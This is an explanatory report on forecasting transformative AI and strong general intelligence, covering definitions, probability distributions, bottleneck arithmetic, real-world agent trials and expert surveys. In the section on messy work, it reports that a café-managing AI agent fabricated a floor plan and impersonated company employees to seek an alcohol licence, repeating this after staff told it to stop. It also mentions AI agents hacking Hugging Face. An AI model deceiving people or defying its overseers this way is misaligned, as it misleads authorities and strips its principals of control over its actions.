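# Timelines for transformative AI and for strong general intelligence, and how to plan across them

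## What transformative AI and strong general intelligence mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or of influence on the world. Governments, companies and individuals use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. The predicted dates range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. Some are forecasting a machine that can do nearly any mental work a capable person can do, which is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others are forecasting transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that causes a change in the economy, science or security on the scale of industrialisation, regardless of which tasks it can do.

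### Transformative AI: a definition by effects

The standard definition of TAI comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). TAI is AI that sets off a change in the world "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

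He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, and this affects timelines. The short definition requires a change in the world, while the first two routes in the long one require only a system with certain capabilities, which a company might have for years before a transition was noticeable. When Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036, it meant that the change would be more or less locked in by then, not necessarily that people would have lived through it, as a footnote in Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* explains.

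Muehlhauser wrote that clarification because most readers pictured far too small a change. Business writers, for example, talk of AI as a "fourth industrial revolution", after steam, electricity and computing. Muehlhauser meant a change as large as the one that followed the first industrial revolution. When he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, that change was far larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, both world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

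In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) give a three-step scale that helps to distinguish the smaller meanings. They start from what all transformative technologies have in common, which they call practically irreversible change. This is change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. They then ask how broad and how extreme the change is.

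| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | How AI might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by ordinary language; automated decision-making |
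| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress themselves shift sharply | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or much of scientific research |

The labels are easy to confuse. Karnofsky's "transformative" is the bottom row, while the row labelled "transformative" describes a much smaller change. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity is forecasting the middle row and may think the bottom one absurd. The boundaries are also imprecise, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge. For example, the effects of surveillance that made an authoritarian government impossible to remove would hardly stay within one domain.

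Other authors use different thresholds for TAI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least 50% of economically useful work, a threshold that a collection of narrow systems could meet together. From here on, this report uses TAI in Karnofsky's sense unless it states an author's lower threshold.

### General intelligence: a definition by range

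AGI refers to what a machine can do, but people define it in many ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, covers eight concepts that forecasters and companies use, including TAI. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A group led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks instead compares a model with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory. In October 2025 the group scored GPT-5 at 57% and found severe weakness in long-term memory. The terms used in the big expert surveys are broader. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, and full automation of labour covers every occupation.

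For planning, the most useful definition of strong AGI is a demanding one agreed on by two opposed camps, one that published a scenario of very fast progress and one that predicts slow, ordinary diffusion. Their joint article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) defines strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. The sections below use the term in nearly the same sense, but set the bar at capable people instead of the very best, across virtually all cognitive tasks.

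An AI system could be transformative while falling far short of strong AGI, a combination called TAI with limited generality. In one of Karnofsky's illustrations, a system reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Engineers might use its results to bring about a speedup in technology like that of the Industrial Revolution. Yet the same system might be too unreliable to book a flight on an ordinary website, and might never learn the habits of the laboratory it works for, however often the staff correct it. The flight example is plausible, since writers in Asterisk from both the fast and slow camps said they would not be much surprised if AI still failed at this task at the end of 2029.

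A system could also count as AGI before it has transformative effects. Karnofsky expected that anything which counted as AGI would probably count as transformative too. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is less sure that the effects would follow promptly. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he compared a new superintelligent system to an amazingly bright graduate. It might have more raw intelligence than any person alive and still be applying for entry-level jobs, because it would lack experience, relationships and other people's trust. He estimated that it would take a further six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

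### Three dates for the same technology

That delay is part of a more general pattern, which Sarma and colleagues divide into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms and public bodies build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to have large-scale effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

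Forecasts of when AI will "arrive" can differ without conflicting, because they may refer to different events. One person might answer 2029, when she expects a laboratory to have a system that can do most office work, 2034, when she expects ordinary firms to be using it for that, or 2045, when she expects to see it in the employment figures. These dates are invented, but all three answers could be sincere and correct. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about professions. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on labour until 2045 may not disagree.

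It is unclear how long the gaps will last. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric machinery did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. A more basic objection comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the slow camp in the Asterisk piece, who regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings. They think developers could build it only through long feedback from real use. If they are right, strong AGI has no first stage that is complete before the second begins.

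Planners need different dates for different decisions. A model that can help someone break into a power grid is dangerous from the day it exists, so planners have to time security measures to the first stage. Retraining programmes can wait for signs of the third stage. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

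### Whether "AGI" is still a useful word

Because AGI has so many meanings, some writers would rather drop the term, as the policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026. Definitions differ on whether the machine must match people or beat them, on most tasks or all, and on whether doing work or learning new things is what counts. These differences matter because AI is jagged. It is superb at some things and poor at others that look no harder, so it may meet different definitions years apart. Today's systems already meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud", which was fine to point at from a distance but is confusing now that we are inside it. She wants people to name the particular milestone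 they think will change things, and say why. Hers include fully automated AI research, because it could set off a runaway improvement in AI, and AI as adaptable as humans, because workers who lost their jobs to it might have no other work to move to.

Ord also compares AGI to a cloud, but he concludes that a vague term can still guide planning while the thing it describes is some way off. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he describes hikers who see a mountain rising through cloud. They rope themselves together for the stretch with poor visibility and pack cameras for the view from above. They were right to bring the rope, even though they later cannot agree on which step took them into the cloud.

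The two are closer than they sound. Ord grants that such words lose their value near the boundary and says that things are already getting unclear. In his own forecast he uses a specific threshold instead of AGI: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (that is, if its aims conflicted with ours) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. So "AGI" may still be precise enough for deciding whether to prepare at all, but it is too vague for comparing one person's 2030 with another's 2045, which is what most readers of forecasts need to do.

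In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, proposed a more concrete milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called it a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The machines would have to repair the grid and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. In time they would also have to invent ways to cope with shortages and changes in the climate that their own industry had caused. Cotra thought such a population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

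Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI that could run a power station does not count while people still run it and no robots are ready to take over. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about more than wording. She admits that there would probably be a period in which a few people still did odd jobs and nobody knew how replaceable they were. For most planners, the larger limitation is that the milestone could come very late, long after AI had drastically changed people's salaries or school systems. It suits her own subject, because AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would not survive either, but even there she warns against waiting for it before taking precautions. Modellers of AI progress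 often watch for a much earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

### How to read a timeline

Once the milestone is defined, a forecast should be a probability distribution over dates, because a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

Suppose a forecaster writes ten arrival dates for strong AGI on ten slips of paper, each equally likely: 2028, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2038, 2045, 2060 and 2100. The mode, the single likeliest year, is 2030, because two slips carry it. Yet only four slips in ten fall in or before 2030, so she thinks it more likely than not that her likeliest year will pass without the event. The median is the year by which the running total reaches 50%, here 2032. The 80% interval runs from the year when the total reaches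 10% to the year when it reaches 90%, so from 2028 to 2060. (In a smooth distribution, a tenth of the probability lies before the interval and a tenth after it.)

Timelines nearly always have this lopsided shape, with a hump in the near future and a long tail to the right, because AI cannot arrive before today but might take a century. The tail pulls the mean of the ten slips to about 2043, later than seven of them. Changing the last slip from 2100 to 2500 would move the mean 40 years later but leave the median unchanged, which is a good reason to quote medians.

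Real forecasts look much the same. Forethought reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divided the same curve by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. The 80% interval is much wider than the three to five years most people would infer if such a forecaster told them "four years", and it still leaves a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it.

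Some people who seem to disagree about timelines may therefore be describing different parts of the same probability distribution. One might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it will probably take ten or twenty. Ord, whose median for TAI is 2038, says that both statements are true of his distribution.

### Hedging and betting

It would be a mistake to plan only for the next presidential term just because it has the largest share of the probability on Kokotajlo's curve. By his own numbers, that bet would lose almost two times in three. A hedge gives up some value in the most likely scenario to avoid a bad result in another.

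Ord gives the example of a town beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The mayor shouldn't simply pick the experts she likes. She needs an evacuation plan now, because one year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. She should also start on the earthworks, because they could save the town if the eruption is ten years away. If the volcano doesn't erupt this year, the hours spent on evacuation drills will have had no visible benefit, but she has to accept that possibility to prepare for both forecasts. Preparing for only one would be a bet on when the volcano will erupt.

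Hedging against AI arriving early means putting somewhat more effort into the near dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Ord thinks governments do far too little of this. He worries that the people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and begun to bet on an early date, although he admits that he can't see everything they are working on.

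## Whether large effects can come before strong general intelligence

Planners usually assume that TAI with limited generality will come first and strong AGI some years later. A machine that does some kinds of work is probably easier to build than one that does them all, but forecasters disagree about whether it could change the world on the scale of industrialisation while people still did everything else. Some think narrow abilities are enough to cause enormous effects. Others think little will change before strong AGI, because the work AI can't do will hold back the work it can. A third group expects something called AGI soon and a transformed world much later, if at all.

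### The case that large effects come first

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is one version of the first view. Drexler argues that AI could develop as a growing collection of specialised services, each doing a bounded task, and that some of them would help build further services. Together, these services could do most of the work people want done without any single system resembling a general-purpose mind.

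Another version starts inside the AI companies. If AI takes over enough of AI research, each generation of models helps to build the next, and later generations can take over other work. The first system in this chain could be excellent at programming but poor at management. This limited kind of AI would come first, but strong AGI might follow within months if the feedback were strong, too soon for anyone to plan around the interval. The evidence so far is about code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats these figures as impressive but inconclusive.

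Misuse of AI could do great harm before strong general intelligence arrives. According to Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs only a model that is good at biology, and large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. Because AI progress has been uneven, the article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. There is some support for this in what happened soon after Wiblin recorded his review in July 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in the same months that AI agents running a café and a shop were losing money. But one break-in is a far smaller effect than a second industrial revolution, and attackers face bottlenecks too. Someone who wants a pathogen,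 for example, must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

### The case that little changes until strong AGI

In a joint article that Asterisk cross-posted in November 2025, the fast and slow camps agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They reasoned that when AI learns to do a task, the people who did it can probably switch to another. When AI takes over one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. Industries hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and rebuild their workflows. Strong AGI would end this pattern because, by definition, it could switch to the next task as well as any person.

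A "normal" technology in this sense can still have large effects. The same writers in Asterisk agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, which would put it near electricity on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. In a footnote, the fast camp added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI if it took a long time to get from matching top people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all. This is a significant concession, because a world in which AI does most jobs but not all is a plausible picture of TAI with limited generality.

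A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law makes the bottleneck argument precise. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, and the rest goes on as before. The unassisted part takes 1 − *s*, the assisted part takes *s*/*k*, and so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, a speedup of about 3.6. An infinitely fast AI would raise the speedup only to 5, because the other 20% of the work would still take as long as before.

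| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is 3 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Even with infinitely fast AI, doubling the pace requires *s* = 0.5, and a tenfold pace requires *s* = 0.9. Whether transformative AI can come before strong general intelligence therefore depends on the bar for "transformative". Ord's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI that did half the work could meet that part of the threshold even if it could not do the other half. With a tenfold bar, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the work, and it would be odd to still call it limited. The last column also helps explain why the joint article predicts such a sharp break. Going from 90% to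 99% of the work raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so most of the possible gain comes when AI does nearly all the work.

The formula assumes that a project needs as much of each kind of work as it did before. In practice, researchers would change the mix of work. If simulations became almost free, they might run thousands and then carry out only the three physical tests worth doing. The formula also assumes that nobody shifts effort to the slow part, either by moving people there from the automated part or by spending the savings on more laboratories. Relaxing either assumption gives a bigger speedup. However, the formula leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. If checking took a tenth of the original project time, the ceiling in the 80% case would drop from 5 to 3.3.

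Nobody has a good measurement of *s*. Writing code is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what Anthropic's staff do, so the company's figure for merged code doesn't justify setting *s* at 0.8. Wiblin doubts that getting all its code instantly would necessarily double Anthropic's research speed, though he says it might do that or slightly more. His guess implies that *s* is roughly half.

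### The case that AGI comes soon and transformation late

Ten years ago, people who worried about AI and people who didn't tended to disagree about when AGI would arrive. Now many of the unworried also expect it within a decade. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests that the disagreement is now about how long AGI would take to change the world. She suspects that many sceptics expect AGI very soon but think that change will take a very long time.

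To illustrate this, she measures the change in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI became able to do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028.

People who believe in a fast takeoff expect automated AI research to produce vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. They expect that AI to need only months, weeks or even days to create things like molecular nanotechnology, which would have taken people hundreds of years. On what now counts as the slow view, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop has to include machines making the chips and the equipment. The world becomes unrecognisable over several years, and people see physical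 signs of the change before the fully automated scientist exists. The sceptics, as Cotra describes them, expect no takeoff. They think AI might make research modestly faster, or that we might need it just to keep up the present pace.

The bottleneck formula helps explain why these answers differ so much. Suppose, for illustration, that thinking and planning take up 60% of the time needed to develop a better battery, and that the rest is spent building cells and waiting for them to age. Making the thinking instantaneous would then yield 2.5 years of progress per year. Thinking would have to account for 99% of the time to yield a century of progress in a year. People who expect a fast takeoff must therefore argue that the proportions would change, because a sufficiently good thinker would need far fewer experiments or could build machines that run them far faster. Sceptics must argue that cells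 would age at the same speed however capable the researcher was. Neither side can yet cite a case involving a superhuman scientist.

If progress continues at the old pace, a country with a six-month lead in AI has a six-month lead in weapons, which would matter little. If each year brings a century's worth of progress, its lead in weapons is 50 years, which might let it impose its will on everyone else. Progress that fast would also change the case for slowing AI down, because a delay would give people a year or two to absorb one century's technology before the next century's arrived.

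Some of the gap that sceptics expect between AGI and transformation comes from how they define AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a weaker form of it, which would have to improve more before it changed the world. A planner who hears "AGI in 2027, transformation in 2050" should check whether the first date refers to strong AGI.

If it does, the speaker must explain what would hold back a system that learns any task as well as a capable person. One possible explanation is caution. As its critics summarize it, *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that safety worries could keep people from using advanced AI for a very long time, maybe decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and also rejects the idea of strict speed limits on AI progress. Yet even the slow camp agreed in Asterisk that if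 someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. The third position is therefore much easier to defend for mild AGI than for strong AGI.

### How AI handles messy work

The choice between the first two positions depends heavily on how soon AI can do the work it is now bad at. By 2026 it was excellent at tasks with clear instructions and a quick way to check the result. It was much worse at what Wiblin calls messy tasks, in which someone has to decide what deserves attention, cope with odd problems, and wait weeks or years to see the effects of a choice. He thinks this is probably the largest uncertainty about AI.

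OpenAI's GDPval measures how well AI does on well-specified computer tasks written by experienced professionals from 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models did better than people on about 40% of the tasks. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. People graded the first round and AI graded the second, which may inflate the newer models' results, but Wiblin points out that less than a year earlier, AI graders also preferred the human work.

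The most realistic tests of AI on messy work are two businesses set up by Andon Labs, a start-up that wants to find out how much autonomy AI can handle. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead AI agent acts as chief executive, while sub-agents handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. People do the physical work but make none of the business decisions.

The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that then ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon gave the agent about $21,000 and told it to run a profitable, friendly café and work out the details for itself. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.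 On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. When old orders no longer fit within that limit, the agent had no memory of placing them.

The agent also invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and impersonated an Andon employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. By Wiblin's count, the café had taken in $10,378 in about two months, while its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as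 much as the café took in.

Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, manages Andon's shop in San Francisco, which sells snacks, candles, books and games. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. They have found some weaknesses in the agent, which interested them more than retail margins. Wiblin judged it decent at daily operations but saw almost no thought about long-term strategy. The balance fell from $94,000 at the opening to $64,000 after three months, and rent accounted for about $22,500 of the drop.

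By September the figure was $60,000, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to order a soda from the AI by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter. The clerk told another publication that he felt almost as though he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He also called the AI a "decent manager" because it was flexible when staff needed time off.

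The losses are weak evidence on their own, because there are only two businesses and no comparable human-run ones to judge them against. City cafés also face fierce competition, and most new ones fail within a few years under human owners too. The specific mistakes are better evidence. A bad human manager might well pick the wrong stock, but few would buy thousands of gloves for a handful of staff, or repeat an impersonation right after getting caught.

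In the AI Village project, groups of models work on real-world assignments, alone or together. Over one to two years they raised $2,000 for charity, drew 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Wiblin finds these results unimpressive. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing, while newer ones plan too much and do too little. The results show no clear trend because the organisers kept changing the models, the assignments and the technical set-up.

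Simulations are easier to compare over time, though less realistic. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine. Scores rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, and the designers think a good human player could pass $60,000. But the winning strategy is odd, since it involves persuading suppliers to sell stock for almost nothing, and some recent models score lower because their developers trained them to be more ethical.

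A newer test comes closer to office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects, designed by experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey. The AI has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 source files, plus thousands of exported emails and Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

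The 3% is hard to interpret because meeting every criterion is a strict standard and the launch results include no human score for comparison. The test is also easier than it looks, because each project spans several weeks but the models do every task in a separate run, without their own earlier work. The results therefore don't show whether a model could complete a whole project. Newer models have since improved on Fable 5.1, the successor to the model that scored 3%. On the November leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,813 points to Fable 5.1's 1,669. These are Elo points, which rank models against one another, so they don't measure how many tasks any model now finishes perfectly.

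Other tests from 2026 help explain how a strong model can finish so little. In a set of business-software tasks that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran in July, the top model passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of whole tasks, because missing one constraint was often enough to fail a task. In a data-analysis test, also by Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 41% on all five. A business could use such a model but would still need a person to check each result. Newer models have the same problem. On 101 spreadsheet-modelling tasks that Snorkel AI lists, the best score is 15.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

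The sharpest improvement is on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges found Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for AI at the test's release. Epoch AI notes that the projects lean towards multimedia work because the judges have to be able to assess the results by eye.

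Wiblin says existing tests can't settle whether AI is catching up on messy work or falling further behind. In the figures above, the answer depends on whether you compare successes or failures. Success on the freelance projects rose more than sixfold, while success on the clean GDPval tasks rose 2.4 times, from about 40% to about 95% (ignoring ties), which suggests AI is improving faster on the harder work. But failures on the freelance projects fell by only 14%, from 97.5% to 84.2%, while failures on GDPval fell by more than 90%, which suggests the gap is widening. The fall in failures probably matters more to someone who wants to replace a whole job, and the rise in successes to someone who wants a useful assistant.

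### Why the wait could still be long

Evidence from 2026 shortened Wiblin's timeline to AGI by about a year. He still thinks AI progress may be slow enough to last into the mid-2030s, and he gives four reasons, each with a serious counterargument.

Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It may need the insight of a superstar researcher, which is far rarer than skill at coding. A believer in short timelines can reply that millions of fast, fairly good AI researchers might manage without a genius, and that AI's judgement is improving too. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on difficult open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months. It also selected cases in which its researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, and its Mythos model suggested a better direction in 64% of them. The figure was only 20% in cases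 where the researchers thought they had chosen well. AI judged the suggestions in both sets of cases. Even the 20% rate would be valuable to a company that could tell which suggestions were better.

Current models may also lack something that general intelligence requires, such as the ability to learn from a few examples, handle situations far from their training, or have original ideas. The best reply is that people who name such obstacles have a poor record. In October 2025 prominent sceptics held that AI agents would need to learn continually on the job, or become a hundred times more reliable, before they could do significant work. Two months later programmers were giving agents whole projects, although there had been no visible progress on continual learning. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but Wiblin counts this as ambiguous because the model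 worked patiently through known methods and showed no sudden insight. The reply is good for coding but weaker for strong AGI, because the Stockholm agent's repeated orders look very much like a failure to keep what it had learned.

Companies improve their coding models by having them attempt problems many times, checking the attempts automatically and reinforcing whatever worked. If this also makes models better at work that no program can check, more of the same training might be enough for human-level ability. If it doesn't, we could get models that are superhuman at programming but mediocre at running a small business. The gains in running vending machines and completing freelance projects suggest that some of the improvement carries over, but developers may also have trained their models on similar work, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Wiblin suspects that the companies know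 more than they have published.

Finally, automating AI research may not speed it up much. A company that replaced its staff with AI would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens to thousands without a radical acceleration, and Wiblin thinks full automation there might only double the pace, or might multiply it by 10 or 20. In the formula, a doubling would mean that half of research time goes on things that extra staff can't speed up. The reply is again that the proportions aren't fixed, because better researchers would choose better experiments and might find algorithms that need far fewer chips. Even a doubling would matter a great deal, since six years of remaining research would take three.

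These four uncertainties affect the two arrivals unequally. A missing ability, or training that doesn't carry over to messy work, would delay strong AGI much more than a superb automated programmer, lengthening the period in which AI is powerful but limited. A shortage of chips would slow progress towards both, and the shortage may get worse. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be using a huge fraction of the world's chip production by 2030, after which it can no longer grow by taking chips from phones and games. If neither has arrived by about then, the following years may be less eventful than the ones before.

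## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say

The arguments so far come from a handful of writers who follow AI closely. In surveys, hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question, so the results can show how common a view is and how it changes over time. Most surveys are about strong AGI or something close to it, and few cover transformation. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In one survey, researchers gave dates 69 years apart in response to two questions that sound almost identical.

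### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility and not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

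The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one, then moved 13 years closer in a single year. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the 50% date was now 2042, which was 18 years away, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey. These are the newest figures in the series, but the answers were 21 months old when they were published and predate all the evidence on messy work in the previous section, including the café and the freelance projects.

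In the forecast "50% by 2047", the 50% is the average probability that the surveyed AI researchers gave to HLMI arriving by 2047, not the share of them who expect it by then. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth, lopsided curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged all the curves. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 50%, so the combined 50% date is 2040, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so another analyst could get a somewhat different date from the same answers.

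The large sample doesn't mean that researchers agree, either. It makes the average more precise, but individual forecasts in 2023 still ranged very widely.

### Why one question gives 2047 and the other 2116

AI Impacts instead asked 774 of the respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when it is possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

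This is strange, because jobs are made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job better and more cheaply too, or will very soon. Yet the 50% dates were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the December 2024 survey, which put FAOL at 2098. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, which could account for part of the gap. It could account for most of the gap only if respondents thought a war or some other disaster was very likely to derail science.

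The order of the questions is a better possible explanation for the later FAOL dates. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

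The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests a third explanation, that respondents expected people to keep AI out of at least one job. Respondents were instructed to consider only feasibility, but some may have taken this expectation into account anyway.

If the order of the questions explains the gap, it isn't obvious which date to prefer. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of real obstacles, which would favor the later date. But AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they started working in it. At the same rate, the median field would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. However, the fields these researchers work in, such as language or vision, may be ahead of robotics.

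For planning, the early part of each forecast may be more useful than the midpoint. The 10% dates are only ten years apart, and even the later one means a one in ten chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2037, before many current mortgages are paid off.

Second-hand accounts can make the comparison more confusing. In their review, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey respondents were forecasting a much harder milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

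### Which parts of the surveys are more reliable

Another difference in question format shifted the 50% date for HLMI by 17 years, more than the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Half the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive by then. On average, the first group put the 50% date 17 years away (2040) and the second put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two.

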